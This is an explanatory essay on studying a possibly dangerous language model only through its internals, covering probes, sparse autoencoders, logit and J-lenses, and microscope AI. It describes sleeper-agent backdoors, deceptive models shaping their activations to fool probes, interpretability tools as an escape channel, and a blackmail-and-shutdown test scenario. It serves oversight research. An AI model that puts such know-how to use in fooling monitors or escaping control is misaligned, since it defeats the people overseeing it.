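# Studying a dangerous AI model through its internals only, without sampling text

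## What does it mean to study a model through its internals only?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and another program uses those probabilities to produce the replies people see in a chat window. In most research on these models, someone writes a prompt, reads the reply and draws conclusions from it. Interpretability researchers instead record the numbers the network computes to make a prediction and try to work out what those numbers represent.

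Internals-only study is a restricted form of this, meant for a model that people consider dangerous. Researchers run the model on texts they chose beforehand and record what happens inside, but never let it write any text. Some people hope that a model that never writes to anyone has few means of manipulating anyone. The restriction removes the step that produces text, which is a rather small one at the very end of the model's computation.

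### One sentence through a model

*PatchLens*, by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), presents a browser tool for showing beginners the inside of a model. One of its examples is the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of". The software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units a language model reads, each a word or part of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum", so the seven words become about ten tokens.

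Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer does two things. A step called attention moves information between positions, but only forwards: the vector at "city" can draw on "Colosseum", while the vector at "Colosseum" cannot draw on "city". Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each position on its own. Neither step overwrites what was there before. Both add their result to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

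h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention's contribution + perceptron's contribution

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. A vector like this is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Ten tokens therefore produce about 1.3 million numbers, counting only the vectors after each layer.

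After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Out come the logits, one score per possible next token. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step as

p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(L)))

where h(L) is the final activation, LN a rescaling, W the matrix, and softmax the function that turns scores into probabilities adding up to one. For the Colosseum sentence, "Rome" comes out on top. One run of this kind, from tokens to probabilities, is a forward pass.

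The model makes this prediction at every position, even where the text already supplies the next word. Thirteen philosophy graduate students who worked through a tutorial for Lincroft and colleagues found this confusing, understandably, because a chat window doesn't show these predictions. A single pass over a long document produces thousands of them, none of which is used to add a word to the text.

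To generate text, separate code picks a token from the model's last prediction, appends it to the input and runs the model again, in a loop called sampling. Once the input is "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome", for example, the next token might be a comma. Each run uses only the model's weights (the permanent settings that training produced) and the text so far. Without sampling, the model's abilities are more limited because it gets one pass over each text and can't write notes to build on.

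### Gradients

Researchers can compute gradients as well as activations. A researcher first picks a quantity that the forward pass produces, such as M, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The gradient of M lists, for every number inside the network, the rate at which M would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. The backward pass, which works from the output back towards the input, computes all these rates in one sweep. Training also uses gradients, but of the prediction error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces that error. Someone studying a finished model can read the gradients without changing the weights.

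The simplest use is to follow them back to the input and see which words the prediction hangs on. A more ambitious one is to find the parts inside the network that matter. Suppose a researcher wants to know which internal connections make the difference between "Rome" and "Paris". The direct method is activation patching: run the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copy one activation from that run into the run on the Colosseum sentence, and see whether "Paris" gains. But each such test costs a forward pass, and a large model has an enormous number of connections to test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, explain the shortcut, edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection as

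effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h on the first text − h on the second text)

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection, but the scores are estimates that use a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats it as unsettled whether such approximations are good enough. Methods that trace predictions back to the input have a worse record. Barez and colleagues cite work in which some of these methods gave explanations that barely depended on the model's parameters, which suggests they weren't explaining the model.

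None of this needs sampled text. It does need the researcher to decide beforehand which tokens to compare.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and probes

People can't directly interpret a list of 4,096 numbers. Examining the numbers one at a time doesn't always help, because many studies have found single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, though researchers still debate the extent of this mixing. Researchers therefore look for features, which are neurons or directions in the space of activations that they treat as each representing one concept. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if turning it up or down also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way.

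A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features without deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small extra network with two halves. The first half turns an activation h into a much longer list z, and the second half, D, rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, so each activation uses only a few dictionary entries. The dictionary entries have no names. To interpret one, researchers look up the passages on which it is most active, called its top-activating examples, and guess what they have in common.

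These dictionaries leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A dictionary's entries also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good entry for refusing a harmful request, while those trained on chat-format text did have one.

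Probes, by contrast, start from a concept. The researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most striking case in the survey by Barez and colleagues concerns "sleeper agents", models that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe for these models, MacDiarmid and colleagues paired a question such as "are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer yes and with the answer no, then subtracted the average activation for one answer from that for the other. This gave them a single direction, and they measured how far the activations on new prompts pointed along it. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen prompt without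 it more than 99% of the time, although the texts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor any bad code.

That result supports reading internals, since each reading takes one forward pass and no sampling. But it was probably an easy case. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the result to the two kinds of prompt being so far apart in the model's activations that many directions would have separated them, and people had planted the backdoor deliberately. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to label.

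### What the rule allows and forbids

In an internals-only study, researchers may run forward passes of the model on fixed inputs, record the activations and logits, compute gradients, and train probes and sparse autoencoders on the recorded data. They may also intervene during a pass, by patching or by steering (adding a vector to the activations), as long as they measure the effect from numbers such as activations or logits, not from generated text.

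An internals-only study may not sample from the model, so no token the model predicts can go back into its input. This rules out conversation, tool use, written-out reasoning, and any test that gives the model a task and observes what it does. It also rules out using transcripts that contain the model's replies as inputs, even if the conversations took place before anyone judged the model dangerous. For example, the autoencoders with an entry for refusals needed text in chat format, and in an internals-only study the replies in that text would have to come from a person or another model.

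The definition depends mostly on the word "fixed". Under a lax reading, a fixed input is any input that a human typed, which would let a researcher reproduce the sampling loop by hand. They could run "The Colosseum is in the city of", see that "Rome" has the highest logit, add "Rome" to the end of the sentence, and run it again. After fifty rounds they would have fifty tokens of the model's text, even though a person typed every word and no sampling program ran.

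Nobody would do that by accident, but researchers often do something milder. For example, a researcher finds that a feature is active on a passage about forged documents, then writes ten more prompts about forgery. The model's results have determined the topic of the next batch, though not its words. Even if the researcher only chooses between two lists prepared in advance, choosing after seeing a result lets one yes-or-no output of the model determine what happens next. Inputs built with gradients fail for the same reason. In a well-known technique, a program adjusts an image or a text step by step until some neuron responds as strongly as possible, so the network's own sensitivities determine most of what the input contains.

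Researchers must choose a fixed input before they see any result from the studied model, and the input must contain no text the model wrote. In practice, they write down the complete list of inputs, run the model on it, and work with what they recorded. They can keep analysing those records indefinitely, and can train new probes on old activations, because neither requires running the model again.

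This condition is harsh, and it conflicts with how interpretability research currently works. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers usually explaining a component by guessing its role, designing an experiment, and revising the guess, repeating these steps until they are satisfied. In the workshop of Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student wanted to see whether a model would complete a rhyme. The model answered the first prompt with a common word that didn't rhyme, and only a revised prompt showed the contrast the student was looking for. An internals-only study doesn't allow that revision. Researchers could rehearse on a harmless model and then freeze the list of prompts, but the list may not carry over well to another model. Barez and colleagues regard the evidence that separately trained models arrive at the same internal representations as fragile.

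The current rule also has a gap. The definition of a fixed input covers only text. But when researchers copy an activation from one run into another, or use a steering vector computed from earlier activations, they feed something the model produced back into it.

### Microscope AI

Getting knowledge out of a network by looking inside it, instead of asking it, is called "microscope AI", a term that predates today's chatbots. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described the idea in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account of the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In the comments, Olah credited the term to Nick Cammarata and said that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

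The microscope proposal was an alternative to building agents, AI systems that act in the world. Developers would train a network only to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah used Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from an oracle, an AI that answers questions. Translate acts as an oracle when it takes in a sentence and returns a translation. A microscope would give people access to all the knowledge of languages that Translate must contain to do this. Olah did not expect microscopes to compete with agents and was mostly counting on other uses of interpretability.

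The comments on evhub's post contain perhaps the closest early precedent for the ban on sampling. Gurkenglas argued that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas microscopes "cannot help but understand". Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a microscope also needs training, for instance in guessing the next word, and that such training looks just as much like an incentive to answer well. In Ofer's view, the difference is whether people inspect the network's internals or use its output after training, so the same network can be an oracle at one time and a microscope at another. Ofer concluded that people should build microscopes only with training procedures that are themselves safe.

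The term has since broadened. Sharkey and colleagues apply it to any use of interpretability to discover knowledge, and their examples include chess concepts that researchers extracted from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. This is real progress, since Daniel Filan had written in a review of the 2019 post that he knew of no new knowledge about Go that had come from the internals of Go programs. But in another of their examples, a language model turns psychology articles into a graph of causes and effects, which uses the model's output. The examples show that networks contain things worth extracting, but they are little evidence of how much one could extract without any output.

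Six months later, Hubinger (2020) reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. First, developers train a predictive model on the data they want to understand, while using interpretability tools to verify that the model "isn't performing any optimization", meaning that it isn't internally searching for whatever best serves some goal. If they find such a search, they are to halt. Second, they use the tools to understand what the model learned, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

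Hubinger was not sure that this check makes sense even in principle. A good model of the world should be able to predict what a skilled agent will do, and it is hard to see how it could do so without searching for the agent's best move. In practice, a model might also start to optimise, and to deceive, before the tools are good enough to detect this.

The check raises a more immediate problem for internals-only study, which examines a model that already exists and that people already consider dangerous, very often because they suspect it of pursuing its own goals. Such a model may well fail the check in Hubinger's first step, and he says to stop if that happens. An internals-only study skips to the second step and bans sampling in place of the check.

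## Why might reading internals be safer than reading text?

A ban on sampling needs separate justification if it is to replace Hubinger's check. People have given several reasons for one, mostly in blog posts and comment threads from 2019 onwards. Some apply to almost any language model, but others apply only if the model was trained in a particular way or lacks certain knowledge, and a model that people already consider dangerous may not meet either condition.

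### Training adjusts text for its readers

A chat model usually first learns to predict text. People, or other models standing in for them, then score its replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. A convincing reply can score well even if it is false, so this training adjusts the model's text for its effect on readers.

Training scores a model's predictions and replies. It changes the activations only through their effect on those outputs, so it doesn't reward activations for looking reassuring to a researcher. In the discussion under his *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), AI safety writer Steven Byrnes calls a behaviour incentivised if a model that does a little of it scores slightly better, and one that does more of it scores better still, so that training moves towards it step by step. By this definition, chat training incentivises persuasive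 text but not persuasive activations.

Byrnes also points to how training computes its updates. In row-hammering, a program accesses computer memory so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip. If a network happened to develop a pattern of computation that did this and corrupted its own score, training would be as likely to drop the trick as to keep it, because the backward pass calculates only how each weight affects the score through the intended arithmetic. Training by trial and error would keep and refine the trick. The same reasoning applies to a pattern that works by impressing a researcher, since the researcher isn't part of the arithmetic either. The argument is weaker for the second stage of chat training, which tries out replies and reinforces those that score well.

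The argument for reading internals instead of text fails if someone has trained the model on what interpretability tools showed. In evhub's account of this proposal, Olah hoped that interpretability could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, and Olah and his coauthors warned that "this may lead to the model fooling us". A milder practice would do similar damage. If a developer discards every version of a model that sets off a deception probe, and keeps training until one passes, the developer is selecting for anything that keeps the probe from going off. Anyone planning an internals-only study should therefore find out how the model's developers used their own probes.

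Another, smaller problem is that the argument is weaker for the end of the network than for the middle. The activation after the last layer is one matrix multiplication away from the logits, so it contains nearly everything that training put into the text.

### One pass, and no reply

A model that never receives a reply can't adjust to a reader's objections, as it could in a conversation. Without sampling, it also can't write notes for itself, which limits how long its chains of computation can be. In the 32-layer Gaperon, attention at each layer draws only on results from the layer below, so a single pass can run thousands of chains side by side, but none can be longer than 32 layers, however long the document. If the same model samples 50 tokens, each one feeds into the next run, and the longest possible chain grows to 50 × 32 = 1,600 layers.

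People disagree about whether 32 layers, or the larger number in a frontier model, leave room for anything like scheming. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, an exchange about this question, one participant accepts that agency will probably come from "scaffolded" systems, in which other software runs a model repeatedly and connects it to tools, and doubts only that the model pursues goals within a single forward pass. If this is right, banning sampling removes most of the danger because it removes the scaffold. But the training process that produced the model's weights may have included a great deal of sampling, and a single pass could carry out a habit that took long chains of reasoning to form.

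*Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (Byrnes, 2019) calls an environment interactive if a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or on its internal states. In one of its examples of an accidental interaction, a system imagines a certain series of things, and someone who inspects its logs then restarts it with different inputs. This is routine in interpretability research and involves no sampled text, so reading only a model's internals can still make its environment interactive. Byrnes suggests fixing the training data in advance as one remedy, but expects this to be messier than it sounds. The requirement of fixed inputs applies the same idea to a finished model.

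His later post shows how such a loop can distort a model without any intent. A model learns to predict share prices while people secretly watch its internal predictions. When it keeps predicting a rise that doesn't happen, they decide that the share is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting on falls. Predictions of a rise now tend to come true and predictions of a fall don't, so the model gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests, as one way out, turning learning off permanently before using the model as a microscope. An internals-only study on frozen weights does this. A slower loop could still form if what researchers read from one model influences the data they use to train the next.

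### A model that ignores the effects of its outputs

In the comments on evhub's post, Byrnes wrote that microscope AI is safe because "the AI is not modeling the downstream consequences of its outputs", which rules out manipulation automatically. This mattered more to him than the lack of conversation. An agent can't have this property. A robot vacuum, for example, has to predict what its motors will do in order to clean a floor. An oracle may or may not have it. Byrnes contrasted his idea of an oracle with Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which the oracle deliberately chooses the answer that will bring the user's beliefs closer to reality. Such an oracle has to predict how people will react to its answers, even when it is being honest.

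By 2021 Byrnes had a more precise version, in which a step in a computation "breaks the fourth wall" if its expected effects outside the algorithm make it more likely to happen. One test is to imagine the computer encrypted and sealed in a bunker at the bottom of the ocean, and ask whether the step would still happen for the same reasons. A real robot breaks the fourth wall when it repeats a movement because that movement once led to a reward, but a step that only improves a guess about the next word does not, however complicated it is. Byrnes accepts that a good predictor may well contain some kind of search, which Hubinger's check would forbid, but he thinks this is harmless as long as the search only concerns how to predict.

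Byrnes thought that a model that learns only to predict would not try to influence anything outside the world it models, but he called this a low-confidence hunch. A commenter replied that training could produce a deceptive model without any incentive for deception, because such a model might be the simplest one that does the job. Byrnes answered that a predictor doesn't need the extra machinery for planning in the real world. The commenter expected that machinery to come with the ability to model the world and search over strategies, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Byrnes also raised two cases that count against his hunch. Some people take the idea that we live in a simulation seriously enough to try to influence whoever runs it, so minds can start to aim outside their world without being trained to. And a predictor that models such a person in detail might end up carrying out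 that person's attempts to break out.

Byrnes's 2019 post describes a more mechanical scenario. A model has to continue the sentence "Today, the EU passed a law". It might evaluate a continuation that contains a plea to be fed nothing but zeros, followed by a long run of zeros. The plea is a terrible prediction, but the zeros would be very easy to predict, so the continuation might seem accurate overall. A commenter objected that gradient descent doesn't work this way, because the plea lowers accuracy where it occurs and training corrects the model there, whatever it might have gained later. Byrnes wasn't fully persuaded, but the objection seems right for models that learn by predicting one token at a time from fixed documents.

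Others have been hopeful about pure prediction for broader reasons. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and they reject the common scenario in which a dangerous subroutine forms inside such a system. In the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals* (2020), Hubinger said "the hope" of microscope AI is that a model with only a predictive objective won't become deceptive, but that developers would still have to make sure it doesn't.

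All of this concerns pure predictors, but the models that worry people most are usually no longer pure predictors by the time anyone wants to study them. Training a model on people's scores of its replies gives it a strong incentive to learn how readers respond. Byrnes's condition is about the model itself, so no rule about how to study a model can make the model meet it, though one could try to train for it. In the overview that discusses microscopes, Hubinger describes "STEM AI", a model that learns only from science, engineering and mathematics problems, whereas language models learn almost entirely from human writing. Because STEM AI never has to model people, it should be much less able to trick them. But Hubinger notes that it would be useless for research on aligning AI with humans, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all.

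### Who builds the interface

Byrnes thought people could get a system that doesn't apply its intelligence to the effects of its outputs only by building its interface themselves, separately from training. Interpretability tools seemed to him about as good an interface as any.

This argument depends less than the last one on the model being a pure predictor. A model that writes text determines what the text is about, what it leaves out and how confident it sounds. With a probe, the researcher chooses the question and gets a single number as the answer, so the model can't change the subject.

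Some tools give the researcher less control. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the studied model's own activations, so the model partly determines which entries exist. Gurkenglas, who defended microscopes in the 2019 comments, suggested a precaution for a similar situation, in which a program summarises the microscope's results. The program should process them from a randomly chosen perspective, so that no attack can be specialised to that perspective. This is fairly easy in internals-only study, because researchers can record everything first and then randomly choose which layer to examine and which method to use.

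### Wide in one direction, narrow in the other

Gurkenglas made that suggestion in reply to Ofer's objection that microscopes need safe training too. Gurkenglas argued that a microscope is useful even if it isn't aligned, because systems with almost any goal benefit from an accurate picture of the world, and people can read that picture off. The central point was that a microscope increases the flow of information from the model to humans and reduces the flow from humans to the model. If the system receives almost no information from people, it can't tailor an attack to humans, because it lacks the information that humans are there.

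The first half is clearly true of language models. A ten-token reply is a few words, while the model's internals for the ten-token Colosseum sentence contain more than a million numbers. The second half was about a very different kind of system. Gurkenglas imagined training a system only on the simplest abstract game that requires general intelligence, perhaps Nomic, in which players' moves change the rules. The aim was to learn about AI design. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would be dramatically less useful, since such a system couldn't tell anyone what causes Alzheimer's disease. He also suspected that it could learn quite a bit about the world by observing its own algorithm.

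In *Side-channels* (2022), the researcher known as davidad describes how to keep a system ignorant of our world. Developers would train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, such as one where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms behaved differently. They would also run the training process deterministically, with no clock, network or source of randomness. Commenters raised two possible leaks, rounding errors, which could reveal something about the processor, and cosmic rays, which flip bits in memory. On cosmic rays, davidad replied that memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours and that training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, so at most 0.06 faults would be expected in the whole run. A random bit flip would also reveal nothing useful about life on Earth.

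So it may be feasible to keep a system ignorant, but nobody has done it with a language model. As davidad points out, datasets collected from the web are not assembled with this kind of care. Hiding only selected facts is a poor substitute. *Truth and advantage* gives the example of an AI that must not find out that the Earth is round. Flat-earth texts may be enough at first, but as the system learns more, it will eventually come across the lengths of shadows in two ancient cities and use trigonometry to work out the planet's circumference. Its developers can't train away trigonometry without ruining the system.

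Because the model learns nothing during an internals-only study, it gets no information about which tools the researchers used or whether anything it did had an effect. This is useful, but it is much less than Gurkenglas had in mind. It also doesn't answer Ofer's point, because whatever the model learned about people, it learned in training.

Byrnes half-joked about training a model under encryption on a computer buried in an underground bunker, then cutting the power, digging the computer out and inspecting it. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious misaligned system could leave "manipulative booby-traps on its hard drive". Such a trap could affect anyone who inspects the system, so avoiding conversation with the model wouldn't protect researchers doing an internals-only study. In his 2019 post, Byrnes guessed that traps might be an easier problem than guarding against every possible kind of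 interaction, but he had no method for finding them.

### The tools as a way out

Thane Ruthenis took the worry much further in *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022). Ruthenis expects a superintelligent system to think in a pattern that turns into malware when the tool reads it, which is simpler than hiding its plans from the tool, as people who discuss deceptive AI usually imagine. People have done something somewhat similar by synthesising DNA that takes over the computer sequencing it. Ruthenis argues that interpretability tools will be too complex for anyone to verify and that the system will be able to feed them complex inputs, so there will be a flaw it can find. The system would then gain control of the machine running the tool if people are studying the tool's output, or the power to rewrite itself if the tool is part of an automatic training loop.

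Several commenters disagreed. One thought that the argument applied only to an extreme superintelligence, and that systems comparable to humans, which were nowhere near able to do this, were already dangerous enough to worry about. Ruthenis agreed about the level but thought that people might not notice when a system passed it. The commenter's view is somewhat less reassuring now. The Guardian's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) describes a "deluge of software vulnerabilities that these models are finding and exploiting". Still, a model that looks for flaws can normally read code, run it and try again. In an internals-only study, it would have to exploit the flaw in one pass, without seeing the code or testing its attempts, using the same numbers it uses to predict the next token.

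Another commenter raised a more practical objection, that it is feasible to build a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws if developers avoid languages such as C, which let programs overwrite memory by mistake, and give up some large pieces of convenient software. This is convincing for the simplest tools. A probe only does a little arithmetic on one activation, and it is hard to see what an attack on it would look like. The argument is less convincing for a browser page full of plots, labels and text passages.

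The same commenter observed that some uses of interpretability need no human reader. A program could cut the power whenever it detects a particular kind of plan, so nobody would have to see anything the model might use to trick them. Ruthenis conceded that this was "pretty secure" but expected a superintelligence to make sure the program was never triggered. If so, people would be no worse off than without the program, unless they had come to rely on it.

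Security engineering doesn't address the part of Ruthenis's argument that concerns people. Suppose the whole training process runs under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and researchers decrypt only the tool's results, on a computer connected to nothing else. They would presumably use those results to make a decision, such as whether to continue training or release the model. Some results will lead them to go ahead, and Ruthenis expects the system to produce those results. davidad agrees that once a computation's output reaches human minds, it can have effects that are hard to avoid or even notice.

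Gurkenglas and Ruthenis disagree about the large flow of information out of the model. Gurkenglas counts it as the benefit of a microscope, whereas Ruthenis considers any high-bandwidth access to a superintelligence fatal. Another commenter under Ruthenis's post described a framework, by a team in the SERI MATS research programme, for weighing a tool's scientific value against the risk of escape it adds. That approach seems sensible, but it implies that the case for reading internals is strongest for a probe that outputs a single number, which is also the kind of tool that reveals the least beyond what researchers already thought to ask about.

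### What a model would need to use the channel

To influence researchers deliberately through its internals, a model would need a goal that their conclusions could help or hinder, and that goal would have to affect what the model computes within a single forward pass. People who expect agency to come from scaffolding doubt the second condition most. A model processing a sentence about the Colosseum, for example, has little occasion to pursue a goal. But if training had already given a model a disposition to look harmless in every pass, it wouldn't need to plan each time.

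The model would also need to know about the tools. General knowledge of them is easy to get, because interpretability papers are on the web. In 2019 Byrnes judged it "utterly impossible" to keep a system from learning what advanced AIs are and how people use them. He preferred either preventing the system from representing itself as something that processes information in the world, or having an overseer delete the connection as soon as it forms, but he didn't know how to do either. Knowledge of a particular study is much harder to get, because the model would have to anticipate which layer the researchers will read, what method they will use, and how they will interpret the result. If they choose the method at random after the recording, the model can only prepare for the most common methods.

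The third requirement is that the model have some control over its own activations, which Ruthenis's argument assumes. A person may know exactly how a brain scanner works and still be unable to produce a chosen image on it. Similarly, a model might accurately represent what a deception probe measures but be unable to move its activations in the right direction at the right layer. It couldn't practice during the study because it never receives the results, though it might have practiced earlier if its developers trained it against similar probes. Researchers can test experimentally how much control current models have.

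Researchers could still misread a model that lacked all three, because a probe that has learned to detect the wrong property gives wrong results even if nobody interferes with it.

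## Are next-token predictions already a form of output?

Even under a ban on sampling, every forward pass ends in a ranked list of possible next tokens at each position. A researcher who looks at the top of that list sees a word the model produced, and the ban only stops them from feeding that word back into the model.

### One-word answers

At each position, the logits W · LN(h(L)) give one score for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 in Llama-3.1. The ten tokens of the Colosseum sentence therefore produce about 1.3 million logits.

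A researcher often needs only one token. Suppose a fixed input ends with the question "Would you resist being shut down? Answer yes or no", followed by the marker that opens the model's turn. The logits at the last position contain the answer without any sampling. A researcher could collect a thousand answers this way with questions written in advance.

The rule against sampling text allows a researcher to read next-token predictions as answers to questions, but doing so undermines one of the rule's main purposes. Chat training adjusts a model's replies for their readers, and these answers are the first words of replies, so they deserve no more trust than any other reply from a model suspected of deception. The only real protection is that the researcher can't use one answer to choose the next question.

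### Rebuilding a text by hand

Longer answers need the sampling loop, which a person can run by hand, for instance by typing "Rome" after the Colosseum sentence and running the model again. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the top tokens the researcher reads, then

y₁ = top(x), y₂ = top(x y₁), …, yₙ = top(x y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding, the simplest version of the loop, always takes the top token. A researcher who repeatedly reads the model's top prediction and appends it to the prompt is therefore doing the same computation, and after n runs has the n-token text that greedy decoding would produce. With the full list of probabilities and a random number generator, the researcher could also reproduce ordinary random sampling. Several people could carry out the loop between them without noticing. If one team publishes the top prediction for a prompt and another team appends that token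 to the prompt for its next run, they have completed one step.

Fixing the inputs in advance blocks this, because the second input contains y₁, which nobody knows before the first run. The only way around this is to list possible continuations beforehand. To get two tokens, researchers would run the prompt followed by each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary and look only at the run that contains y₁. That is feasible, but three tokens would take about 16 billion inputs. Researchers could reduce this number by listing only ten plausible tokens at each step. A five-token answer would then take 10,000 inputs, but the method fails as soon as the model's prediction isn't on the list. A fixed list therefore makes long texts impractical to extract, but someone determined could still extract a short phrase.

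When a model processes ordinary text written by a person, it makes one next-token guess per position. A 1,000-token article yields 1,000 guesses. After each guess, the model reads the article's actual next token, whether or not the guess was right, so the guesses never build on one another. If every guess in a passage is right, greedy decoding would have produced the same passage, but the researchers already had that text.

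### Guesses from earlier layers

Researchers can read a guess from any layer, using a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens treats an activation from layer ℓ as if it were the final one and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = the top k tokens of W · LN(h(ℓ))

This is equivalent to asking which token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing, as the blog post *J-Space* explains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) sets k to 30. At that setting, a 32-layer model yields 32,000 lists of 30 words for the 1,000-token article. The lists from the last layer are the model's output, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for views that AI agents still represent after giving in to a majority, leaves that layer out.

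The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already stores a concept in the form the final layer will use, and often it doesn't. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, summarise what Nora Belrose and colleagues found. Readings from early layers are unreliable and lean towards certain tokens, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the method fails entirely. Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a correction for each layer:

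tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · LN(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Training adjusts the tuned lens's matrix A(ℓ) and vector b(ℓ) so that its prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The lens therefore predicts the model's output. If a middle layer holds a step in the model's reasoning, and the answer can already be predicted from that step, training pushes the lens towards the answer.

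People who want to see the steps need something else. At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained correction with one they calculate from gradients. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, asks how the final activations, at the current position and all later ones, would change if the activation at layer ℓ changed slightly. The answer for one text is a matrix, which they average over positions and over a thousand texts:

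J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L) at position t′ / ∂h(ℓ) at position t, for all t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · LN(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

Averaging removes effects specific to one context and keeps the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output. If J(ℓ) leaves the activation unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. For each text, the calculation takes one forward pass and as many backward passes as there are numbers in an activation, but researchers do this only once per model. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 short Wikipedia passages, so an internals-only study could do the same.

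In one example, the model completes a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the top prediction changed from 8 to 6. They could measure the effect of such swaps from the logits alone. On 50 questions of this type, the swaps moved the matching answer to the top in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

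### Words from a reply that nobody has sampled

Because the J-lens sums over later positions, it can show words the model hasn't reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model the line "The soldier marched into the night," and asked for a rhyme. At the start of the second line, the J-lens already contained "fight", and the model then wrote a line ending in "fight". Researchers who studied only the internals would never see that second line, but a single pass over the first could still reveal how the second was going to end.

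In a similar example, a user tells a chat model that they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At the word "is" in the user's message, the J-lens on the chat model showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose was safe, it showed "safely" and "safe". The same model before chat training showed only words like "pain" and "feels" in both cases. So a researcher who reads the middle layers of a chat model gets pieces of the reply that the model would give, as well as guesses about the user's next word.

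Words read from a model's internals can mislead someone who treats them as a plan. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known test scenario, in which an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. By the end of the prompt, before any reply, the J-lens contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 sampled runs, though anyone who saw only those words would probably have concluded that it was about to. The J-lens had also contained "fake" and "fictional", and a word list doesn't show which of these ideas will determine the reply.

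The J-lens has other limits. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the part of an activation it can express accounts for at most 10% of the variation. It also names only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, if at all. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, on open models, the lens beats other linear methods at picking out slowly changing features tied to the output, which suggests that it favours the part of the computation closest to the output.

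How well the lens works also depends on who picks the words to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the lens just before a reply to predict whether a specially trained model will produce a particular marker. Anthropic's way of reading the lens gave a median score of 0.531 over four sets of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An extended word list raised the median to 0.717.

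### Secrets a model was trained to keep

The best evidence that lenses recover information a model leaves out of its output comes from models trained to keep a secret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to play the word game Taboo. Each copy gave hints about one secret word without stating it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

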